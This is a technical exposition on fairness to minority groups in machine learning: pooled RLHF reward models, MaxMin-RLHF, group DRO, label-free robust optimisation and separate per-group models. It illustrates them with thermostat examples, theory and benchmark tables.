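A mismatch in the reward model matters to users only if it changes the chatbot's answers. Chakraborty and colleagues define the *alignment gap* as the highest value any language model could achieve under a group's own reward function, minus the value achieved by the model trained on pooled preferences. Both values include the penalty for moving away from the original model. The alignment gap is thus a form of minority regret, with reward in place of loss. Their main theorem gives the bound

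gap ≥ (λ / 64β²L) · ε(1 − η) / D²,

where λ measures how well the answers' features can be told apart and L depends on the smallest probability the language model gives to any answer.

The appendix does not support this formula. It first shows that the gap is at least λ/(4β²L) times the *square* of the distance between the two sets of weights. The lower bound on that distance is ε(1 − η)/4D, and squaring it gives

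gap ≥ (λ / 64β²L) · ε²(1 − η)² / D².

In the last line of the proof, Chakraborty and colleagues square 4D but not ε(1 − η). Since ε(1 − η) can't exceed 1, the corrected bound is never higher than the published one. When η is 0.1, the published bound is 1.6 times too high if ε is 0.7 and 11 times too high if ε is 0.1. The corrected bound also levels off as the minority shrinks. Its factor (1 − η)² also governs the minority's excess in the thermostat problem under squared loss.

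The constants make the bound very weak in practice. L is 1/c, where c is the minimum probability that every possible answer must have. A long answer can have a probability far below one in a trillion, so L can be far above a trillion. The same proof should also divide by L², which lowers the bound further. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that a distinctive group must lose something from a shared reward model, but it gives almost no information about how much.

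### What happened as the minority shrank

Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, to test how the ratio of two groups in the training data affects a single reward model. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The majority wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the minority wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. At each ratio, the researchers measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

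| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Unweighted mean | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report the unweighted mean as total accuracy, and it falls by about 12 points. A developer who tested the reward model on a random sample of users would see the weighted figure in the last column, which is about 0.69 at both ends. That figure does not show the 28-point fall in the minority's accuracy, because the majority's accuracy rises by 5 points and has ten times the weight.

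About three quarters of the drop in minority accuracy occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, as one would expect when two groups want opposite things and the reward model can fit only one of them. At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. A language model trained on its scores would tend to move away from what the minority wants. The figures come without margins of error, so the small changes in majority accuracy after 2:1 may be noise.

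A smaller experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority, 80% of the simulated users, preferred positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority preferred short ones. A review can satisfy both groups, but ordinary RLHF still produced long, positive ones. Averaging doesn't fully explain this, because the pooled preference would favour the shorter of two equally positive reviews by 60 to 40. The reward model may have failed to learn the weaker signal, or the language model's score may have been easier to raise through sentiment.

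### Training for the group with the lowest reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* proposes giving each group its own reward model but still training a single language model. Chakraborty and colleagues train it to maximise the lowest group reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Their method extends the idea behind worst-group training from prediction tasks to chatbots.

Developers rarely know which group each annotator belongs to, so the method first sorts annotators into a fixed number of clusters. It starts with one reward model per cluster and assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to their recorded choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. With 60 simulated annotators drawn from two groups, every annotator was in the right cluster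 after four rounds. During the final training, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the resulting models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, judged first by the majority's preferences and then by the minority's.

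| Majority taste / minority taste | Max-min | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Compared with the 10:1 models, max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But the paper describes an even mix of annotators for max-min training, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the minority's gain is 8 points for expert answers and only 2 or 3 for the other two tastes, which is weak evidence with 50 prompts.

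Max-min training also needs a common scale for the groups' rewards, and comparisons don't provide one. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, because only differences between scores matter. But it could stop that group from ever having the lowest reward. A developer has to fix the scale in some other way before "worst-off group" has a definite meaning.

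### When the minority supplies few comparisons

A separate reward model for a small group has to learn from that group's few comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training served them worse as their share fell. The minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came near the majority's.

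Their alternative splits each group's reward into traits all groups share, such as a liking for brevity, and the weight each group gives them. The model learns the traits from everyone's comparisons, and only the weights are specific to a group. In their theory, the error bound for a minority's reward then shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole data set instead of the minority's part. For a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons, this makes the bound smaller by a factor of ten, although the two bounds measure error in slightly different ways.

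Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority wanted mainly positive sentiment with some brevity. For the mathematics, the majority wanted mainly short answers and the minority mainly step-by-step explanations, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. With the true rewards, max-min training reached 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics.

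| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared traits helped at every minority size on the reviews, but only up to 10% on the mathematics. This is probably because sharing restricts what the reward model can learn about a group, which does little harm when the group's own data are scarce but more once there are enough. Chance in training may also have affected the results, since max-min training did better on the mathematics with a minority of 1% than with one of 5%.

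Information about individual users can reduce the conflict itself. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a test population with five preference types. Two majority types made up 60% and 25% of users, and three minority types made up 5% each. An ordinary pooled reward model predicted 78.8% of the majority types' choices but only 31.5% of the minority types', for an overall accuracy of 71.7%.

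| Reward model | Minority types | Majority types |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With a learned code for each user | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| With extra weight on minority users | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| *PAFO* | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| With further training on minority users only | 82.7% | 49.4% |

A code for each user, like the badge in the thermostat example, lets the model give different people different scores. Two other personalised methods left minority accuracy at 31% and 34%, so being able to personalise is not enough if training does little to make the model use that ability. *PAFO* first trains specialist reward models for the groups, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's scores for its own group. The final model receives the user's code and past choices but no group label. It served the minority types better than the model with user codes alone, without lowering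 the majority's accuracy.

### Gaps between groups of equal size

A pooled reward model can also favour one of several equally large groups. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed and one technical. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 56.2% accuracy and the other two groups' with 41.2% and 40.3%.

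Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority and blame the gap on the dominance of common preferences. But all three groups had 20 raters, so size alone cannot explain the gap. One possible cause is that any two groups that agree on a comparison outvote the third, so a group that often agrees with one of the others will be on the winning side more often. The reward model was also linear, which may capture some tastes better than others.

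The pooled model was a poor baseline because its overall accuracy was 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training separate reward models for clusters of raters raised overall accuracy to 67.9% and narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points, even though the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well. The experiment supports the view that pooling can harm groups whose tastes conflict, but it provides no evidence about the effect of a group being small.

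### Ratings from real people

Simulated annotators have exaggerated tastes and apply them consistently, so they may overstate the conflict between groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of their conversations with chatbots, to test a general-purpose reward model on raters from Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

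The general model correctly predicted 58.6% of these raters' preferences on average, ranging from 51.6% in Mexico to 64.1% in South Africa. Further training on ratings from each country raised the average to 62.1%. Accuracy rose by 9 points in Mexico but fell by 2 in South Africa, perhaps because the extra data was too limited or too noisy. These differences are much smaller than those in the simulations.

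People in different countries may share most of the preferences a reward model has to learn. When Oh and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which a country's raters disagreed with the general model, between a third and a half of the data remained. Training on those alone lowered average accuracy to 46.9%. Their best method, which reached 63.4%, gave less weight to comparisons in which the raters strongly contradicted the general model. This reduces the influence of careless ratings, but could also suppress the views that most distinguish a minority.

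The study did not vary the countries' shares of a common training set, so it can't show how accuracy depends on group size. A country's average can also hide groups within the country that are badly served. Oh and colleagues tested how well the models predicted recorded ratings, but did not measure whether people were more satisfied with a chatbot trained on the new reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict individual preferences, found that leading models still struggled.

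### Disagreements that need a common answer

Predicting a group's preferences more accurately does not always justify following them. If one group of users prefers to hear that a vaccine is dangerous, a chatbot that tells them so satisfies their preference but misinforms them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) considers a broader form of this objection, that shared standards let people know what to expect from a chatbot and let regulators audit it. If everyone's chatbot behaved differently, nobody could easily check whether chatbots treated people fairly.

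Gârbacea replies that a chatbot can adapt some things and keep others fixed. Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise mainly affect the person who receives the answer, so they can vary freely. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that could harm other people must stay the same for everyone. Topics that involve values fall in between, and Gârbacea would allow adaptation there only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.

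This reply is convincing for the experiments with simulated annotators. Those annotators disagree about style, preferring simple or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly answers. A user could settle any of these differences with one sentence in the prompt, and the groups don't need to share an answer. Most of the fall in minority accuracy from 0.704 to 0.42 could therefore be avoided by telling the reward model who the user is and what they want.

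The reply is weaker where people disagree about which category a question belongs to. People with different values can disagree about whether a blunt answer about suicide, or a sympathetic account of a religious practice, is a matter of tone or of safety. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation and a right to contest the limits, but this would still produce one rule for people who disagree. For such questions, the developer has to choose how to combine their judgements, and that choice affects whose view prevails. In the example with three answers, Borda count selects Y, while majority labels based on enough votes select X.

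## Minimising the worst group's risk instead

ERM resolves conflicts between groups by weighting each group by its size. A developer can instead train the model to minimise its worst-group risk. This protects a group regardless of its size, but it may raise the risk for other groups, and it is hard to do well when the group has few examples or nobody has labelled its members.

### The minimax objective

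*Minimax* training looks for the model f in the class with the lowest value of

max over groups g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the risk of group g. Group shares do not appear in this formula. In the thermostat problem with a minority of 10%, moving the dial towards the minority's value lowers the minority's risk and raises the majority's until the two are equal at the midpoint.

| | ERM | Minimax |
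|---|---|---|
| Dial, if the groups want 20 and 24 degrees | 20.4 | 22 |
| Minority's excess | 0.81Δ² | 0.25Δ² |
| Majority's excess | 0.01Δ² | 0.25Δ² |
| Aggregate excess | 0.09Δ² | 0.25Δ² |

Each minority member's loss falls by 0.56Δ², and each majority member's loss rises by 0.24Δ². The average loss rises because there are nine majority members for every minority member.

The dial stays at 22 degrees however small the minority is. This stops the feedback from departing users, because the model no longer moves towards a group that is slightly larger. But when the minority is one in a thousand, keeping the dial at 22 raises the aggregate excess from 0.001Δ² to 0.25Δ².

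Minimax training minimises the worst group's risk, which often makes the groups' risks equal even though that isn't the aim. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that if another model gives every group the same risk, no group has a higher risk under the minimax model. Requiring equal risks may therefore raise some groups' risk without lowering any other group's.

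Diana and colleagues also describe a compromise that limits every group's risk and minimises the average within that limit. With a limit of 0.49Δ², the thermostat's dial moves to 21.2 degrees. The minority gets 57% of the improvement that full minimax training would give it, while the aggregate excess rises by only a quarter as much.

### Group DRO step by step

Because the worst-group risk is the highest weighted average of the group risks, training can alternate between raising the weights of badly served groups and improving the model under the current weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this idea into an algorithm for neural networks, known as *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Every group starts with a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. The computer then repeats four steps:

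1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Calculate the current model's loss on the example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step size proportional to the group's weight.

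Suppose Δ and η are both 1, both weights start at 0.5 and the thermostat is at ERM's setting. After one update for each group, the minority's weight is about 0.69. The weights eventually settle back at 0.5 each, where the two losses are equal. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-group risk and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary gradient descent.

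Giving each group a fixed weight of one half would have produced the same thermostat setting. Sagawa and colleagues prove that fixed weights that yield the minimax model always exist when the losses and the model class are convex, but finding them requires solving the minimax problem first. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such weights may not exist. In one example with two cases, the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting selects a model with a worst loss of 1.

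Diana and colleagues use a slower method that retrains the model completely in each round and then raises the weights of groups with high errors. The final predictor picks at random from the models produced in all the rounds. Randomness can help when a compromise is otherwise impossible. If the correct answer is always "yes" for one group and "no" for the other, any fixed answer has a worst-group error of 100%, but a coin toss reduces it to 50%. With two groups, their theorem guarantees a worst-group risk within 0.01 of the best possible after about 3,500 rounds.

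### Protecting groups without labels

Speech recognition companies rarely know each user's accent. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore train the model to minimise its highest average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original.

Let w(z) be the frequency of case z in the minority divided by its frequency in the whole population. Averaged over the population, w is 1. The *chi-square divergence* between the minority and the population is the population average of (w − 1)², and a chi-square ball of radius r contains every reweighting of the population with a divergence of at most r. If the minority is in the ball, the worst average loss over the ball is at least the minority's risk. Lowering that worst case therefore lowers an upper bound on the minority's risk, without requiring anyone to know who belongs to the minority.

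The radius must be large enough to include the minority. Since the minority is a fraction α of the population, w can never exceed 1/α. Hashimoto and colleagues replace (w − 1)² by its largest possible value, which gives a radius of (1/α − 1)² for a group with up to half the population. A smaller radius is enough. Because w averages 1,

average of (w − 1)² = average of w² − 1 ≤ (1/α) · (average of w) − 1 = 1/α − 1.

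The radius can be 9 instead of 81 for a minority of 10%, and 99 instead of 9,801 for a minority of 1%. The worst-case loss over a ball of radius r is at most R + √(rV), where R is the average loss and V its variance, so the smaller radius also gives the earlier limit based on the spread of losses. For a minority of 10%, that limit is three standard deviations above the average, compared with nine for the larger radius. A radius of 81 would be right for a minority of about 1.2%, so a developer who uses it for a minority of 10% trains against far more extreme groups than intended.

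Training does not have to search through all these reweightings. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any reweighting in the ball and any number η,

average of w · loss ≤ η + average of w · (loss − η)₊ ≤ η + √(1 + r) · √(average of (loss − η)₊²).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the average of w² is at most 1 + r. At the best η, the right-hand side equals the worst case over the ball, and this is called the *dual form*. Hashimoto and colleagues write √(1 + 2r), the constant for a divergence defined with a factor of ½, instead of √(1 + r). Their bound is still valid but looser.

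In the dual form, training ignores every case with a loss below η and gives the largest losses the most influence. In the thermostat example, this selects 22 degrees without group labels, because everyone in a group has the same loss. If losses vary within groups, training concentrates on the cases with the largest losses across all groups, which may include few people from the minority it was meant to help.

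A tighter upper bound on the worst group's risk is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that CVaR lies between the worst group's risk and the chi-square bound. CVaR's weakness is that when α is small, the model has few examples to learn from at each step.

Both methods need an estimate of α. Li and colleagues show how to get one without learning anyone's group for certain. Each person is asked whether they belong to the minority, tosses a coin, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer according to the second result. If a fraction β say they belong to the minority, its estimated share is 2β − ½, so 30% of positive answers imply a minority of 10%. With 1,000 people, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage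 points, which is large compared with a 10% share.

Neither method improves on minimising average loss when the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The worst reweighting then puts as much weight as possible on misclassified cases, as Hashimoto and colleagues note from earlier work, so the worst-case loss depends only on the overall error rate. CVaR, for example, equals the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. A model with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest robust error. DRO without group labels can change a classifier only because training uses a graded loss, such as logarithmic loss, instead of the error rate.

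### The autocomplete trial

Hashimoto and colleagues found that chi-square DRO kept accuracy at about 80% in the simulation where repeated ERM training eventually neglected one of two groups. Even when the minority's share was 1%, accuracy for that group was 75%.

They then tested the method with people. They trained ten simple autocomplete models on 366,361 tweets in African American English and Standard American English, using ERM and DRO on each of five mixes of the two dialects. Each of 1,000 online workers retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one model, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing.

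Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to simulate what would happen over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority.

The trial assigned workers to a dialect by the tweets they retyped, regardless of the dialect they used themselves. It therefore measured how well the models completed each kind of text, but not whether speakers of African American English would keep using the system. The minority also ended up more satisfied than the majority. Hashimoto and colleagues think workers valued help with slang more than help with common words, so part of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what users want.

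### Why extra weight can stop working

The minimax objective may make no difference when training a large neural network. If the network fits every training example almost perfectly, every group's training loss is near zero, and so is any weighted average of those losses. ERM and group DRO then have the same solutions, although the network may still fail on new cases from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this with pretrained networks on three benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new cases, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

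| Data set | Training examples fitted almost perfectly | Strong penalty on large weights | Training stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | not reported | 66.0 / 77.7 |

When a penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, the network still makes some errors on the training data. With ERM, these errors fall mostly in small groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Regularisation alone therefore made ERM worse for the smallest groups on the two image tasks. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than ERM's.

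Fixed weights have the same limitation. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested class weights with ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights mattered early in training, but for most ratios their effect eventually disappeared. Penalising large values of the network's parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) links this to theory for linear models, where importance weights affect how fast a model trains on perfectly separable data. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect faded.

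### Balancing by discarding data

A developer can discard examples from the large groups instead of giving small groups more weight. On perfectly separable data, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which is determined only by the examples nearest to it. Changing the weights doesn't move this boundary, but removing some of those nearest examples can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for one model of heavy-tailed data that cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error of a widest-margin classifier.

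Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on four benchmarks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. *Reweighting* here means drawing examples so that every group appears equally often in training, and *subsampling* means cutting every group to the size of the smallest.

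| Data set | ERM | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead in the average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, subsampling averages 82.2%, against 81.3% for both group DRO and reweighting. Subsampling uses only a small fraction of the data, such as 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds. That is probably enough only because the network was already trained on other photographs.

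Subsampling was also the least sensitive to regularisation. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised models, subsampling lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting 12. They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it trained about seven times faster than group DRO.

Simple balancing is too crude for MultiNLI. The misleading negation words appear in only about 7% of its training examples, so most of what the model needs to learn has nothing to do with them. Yet subsampling discards more than 95% of the examples to remove this one shortcut. Group DRO can keep using all the data and raise a group's weight only while its loss is high.

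The largest differences came from how the researchers chose the final model. When they selected it by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. The selection method also helps explain why ERM did so much better on Waterbirds here than in the 2019 experiments. A few group labels in the validation data may improve worst-group accuracy more than a special training method does.

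### Methods that infer the groups

More recent methods try to infer the groups from a model's errors or internal representations. Garg and colleagues calculate that if a minority is 5% of the data and a bird classifier follows the background 98% of the time, about 72% of the classifier's errors are on minority examples. Their method separates easy from hard cases and trains specialised parts of the network for each.

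Kim and colleagues instead cluster TabPFN's representations of the training rows and run group DRO on the clusters, adjusting only 0.016% of the network's parameters. In their simulation, the median share of a minority case's attention that went to its own group rose from 23% to 56%. Worst-group accuracy also improved substantially on average across five real data sets.

Gourabathina and colleagues made the most extensive comparison, testing methods on seven data sets without using group labels for training or for choosing the final model. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of three of the methods on each data set. Their own method, MARLA, finds the directions in a trained network's representation where its errors concentrate and learns a small correction along them.

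| Data set | ERM | CVaR training | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 60.2 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 62.9 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 50.2 | 75.3 |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 72.1 | 38.3 | 78.2 |

CVaR training, the closest method here to Hashimoto and colleagues' proposal, beat ERM on only three data sets and did far worse on MIMIC-IV. CVaR still provably limits a group's risk, but the limit can be too loose to produce a good model. When the researchers used race labels to choose the final model, CVaR's result on MIMIC-IV rose to 76.3%, so much of the failure came from model selection.

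MARLA, which uses no group labels, can sometimes come close to a method that uses them. Garg and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA for group DRO with full labels. MARLA nearly matches group DRO on Waterbirds but is 6.5 points lower on CelebA.

### Outliers and wrong labels

A method that concentrates on high losses cannot easily distinguish a person the model serves badly from one whose data is wrong. Suppose 88% of workers want the thermostat at 20 degrees and 10% want 24, while the remaining 2% want 20 but are wrongly recorded as wanting 40. These errors raise ERM's setting from 20.4 to 20.8 degrees. They raise the setting that minimises the average of the worst 10% of squared losses from 22 to 24 degrees, a shift five times as large.

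Group labels reduce the damage from incorrect records but do not remove it. If those records carry the majority's label, group DRO sets the dial to 21 degrees instead of 22. The errors raise the majority's measured risk, so the method moves the setting towards what the majority wants, at the minority's expense.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach conflicts with classical robust statistics, which discards outliers. Later methods limit the influence of single examples. MARLA caps its weights, and Li and colleagues use each example's gradient to find and remove possible outliers. Any such filter may also remove real members of an unusual group. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. They advise against using their own method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

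### The cost of small samples

Minimax training protects a small group as much as a large one but does not supply more data about it. Diana and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a group's training error and its error on new cases. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples from that group, so the smallest group limits what the developer can guarantee. Training without group labels does not avoid this problem. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound for CVaR in which α times the sample size replaces the sample size. With α at 0.01, 100,000 examples give about as much precision as 1,000 would for an ordinary average.

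On Waterbirds, with a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's number of examples and C is a constant the developer chooses. When C is 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A higher C favoured the small groups too much and harmed the larger ones.

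The worst group's error rate is also difficult to measure. If 64 groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the developer tests 56 cases from each, the worst group will typically appear to have an error rate of about 20%, and a developer who tries to reduce that figure is responding to chance. Part of this problem is hidden in Waterbirds, because its makers put each type of bird equally often on land and water in the validation and test sets. Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing a model would be harder with validation data as unbalanced as the training data.

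### Which groups to name

Group DRO protects only the groups the developer names. Suppose 90% of workers want 20 degrees, 5% want 24 and 5% want 16. ERM gives 20 degrees, and both minorities have a squared loss of 16. If the developer names only the majority and the group that wants 24, group DRO gives 22. The named minority's loss falls to 4, but the unnamed minority's rises to 36, so the worst-group risk across all three groups more than doubles.

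Broad named groups may also hide neglected groups within them. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 5% for young men and older women and 35% for young women and older men, and all four groups are the same size. The error rate is 20% for men, women, young people and older people. A new model with an error rate of 20% for all four smaller groups would leave the worst named group no better off, so the objective gives no reason to prefer it. Kearns and colleagues called this kind of problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

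Minimax training allows overlapping groups, so Diana and colleagues can protect combinations such as race and sex together. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 groups, many of which may have too few examples for a reliable estimate.

Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group for which, if it is left out, either an ERM solution is optimal for the remaining groups or a group DRO solution can be worse than ERM for the omitted group. The theorem does not imply that every omission does harm. In their tests on chest X-rays, they defined the training groups by race or by sex, then measured accuracy on every combination of the two. Worst-group accuracy was about 70% with group DRO and 42% with ERM. On toxic comments, group DRO with one identity named at a time had a worst-group accuracy of 63% to 67% across all identities.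 ERM scored 48% in that test but 63% in another on the same data set, so the gain there is less certain.

Roughly correct groups can also be enough to improve worst-group accuracy substantially. In the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Combined with the hair label, these attributes made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy across the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the developer named the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a close substitute for sex in photographs of celebrities, so this result is weak evidence for how well the method works when the developer has no good substitute.

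## One model or several

When reducing one group's error raises another's, minimax training balances those errors differently, but everyone still has to use the same model. A developer who knows which group each person belongs to can instead train a separate model for each group. This removes the conflict between the groups, but each model then learns from fewer examples.

### What separate models can fix

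*Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two inputs, a number and the person's group. When the number is positive, the right answer is "yes" for the majority and "no" for the minority, and when it is negative the answers are reversed. Without the group input, the most accurate linear classifier gets every majority case right and every minority case wrong. Adding the group input doesn't solve the problem, because a linear model multiplies the number by the same coefficient for everyone. No single linear classifier can beat a coin toss for both groups, but a separate linear classifier for each group makes no mistakes.

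Dwork and colleagues define the *cost of coupling* as the largest amount, over all data distributions, by which the best single model's average loss can exceed that of the best separate models for each group. They prove that with two groups it is at least 0.25 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, even when the single model receives the group as an input. The cost of coupling is zero for decision trees of unlimited size, because they can branch on the group first.

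A tiny difference in size can determine which group a single model serves. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) describe two groups, with 604 and 600 training examples, whose data follow opposite patterns. Training a separate classifier for each group gives both an error rate of 33%. A single classifier trained on the pooled data fits the larger group, so the smaller group's error rate is 67%. Requiring the pooled classifier to be equally accurate for both groups gives each an error rate of 50%, which is worse for both than separate classifiers.

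The developer can still coordinate the separate models. In Dwork and colleagues' method, training produces several candidates for each group, which differ in how many people they accept. The developer then picks the combination with the lowest *joint loss*, which can penalise differences between groups as well as errors. Too large a penalty leads to levelling down. For two groups with risks R₁ and R₂, Dwork and colleagues consider

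(1 − λ)(R₁ + R₂) + λ|R₁ − R₂| = 2λ · max(R₁, R₂) + (1 − 2λ)(R₁ + R₂).

At λ = ½, this is the minimax objective. Above ½, the last term is negative, so raising the better-served group's risk towards the other's improves the objective.

### The break-even point

The thermostat problem shows when a group has enough data for its own model. Suppose a developer surveys n people, a fraction α of them from the minority, and individuals vary around their group's preferred temperature with variance σ². If everyone shares a dial set to the average answer, the minority's expected excess is

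(1 − α)²Δ² + σ²/n.

The first term is the squared disagreement that the minority bears, and the second is the estimation error from surveying only n people. With its own dial, the minority bears no disagreement, but its estimation error is σ²/(αn). The separate dial is better for the minority when

(1 − α)²Δ² > σ²/(αn) − σ²/n,

in other words, when the disagreement it bears exceeds the extra estimation error from using only its own answers. This simplifies to

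αn > σ² / ((1 − α)Δ²).

The left side is the number of minority members in the survey. For a small minority, the right side is close to σ²/Δ², so the number of examples from the group matters far more than its share.

In the table, the groups' preferred temperatures differ by half a degree, individuals have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the minority's share is 10%. The entries are expected excess losses in squared degrees.

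| People surveyed | Minority, shared dial | Minority, own dial | Majority, shared dial | Majority, own dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.283 | 0.800 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| 178 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.207 | 0.040 | 0.0065 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 0.203 | 0.004 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The break-even point is 178 people, 18 of them from the minority. The same algebra for the majority also gives n > σ²/(α(1 − α)Δ²), so if individuals vary equally within both groups, separate models help both groups above that size and hurt both below it. A minority member gains or loses 81 times as much as a majority member. If individuals vary more in one group than in the other, the groups' break-even points can differ.

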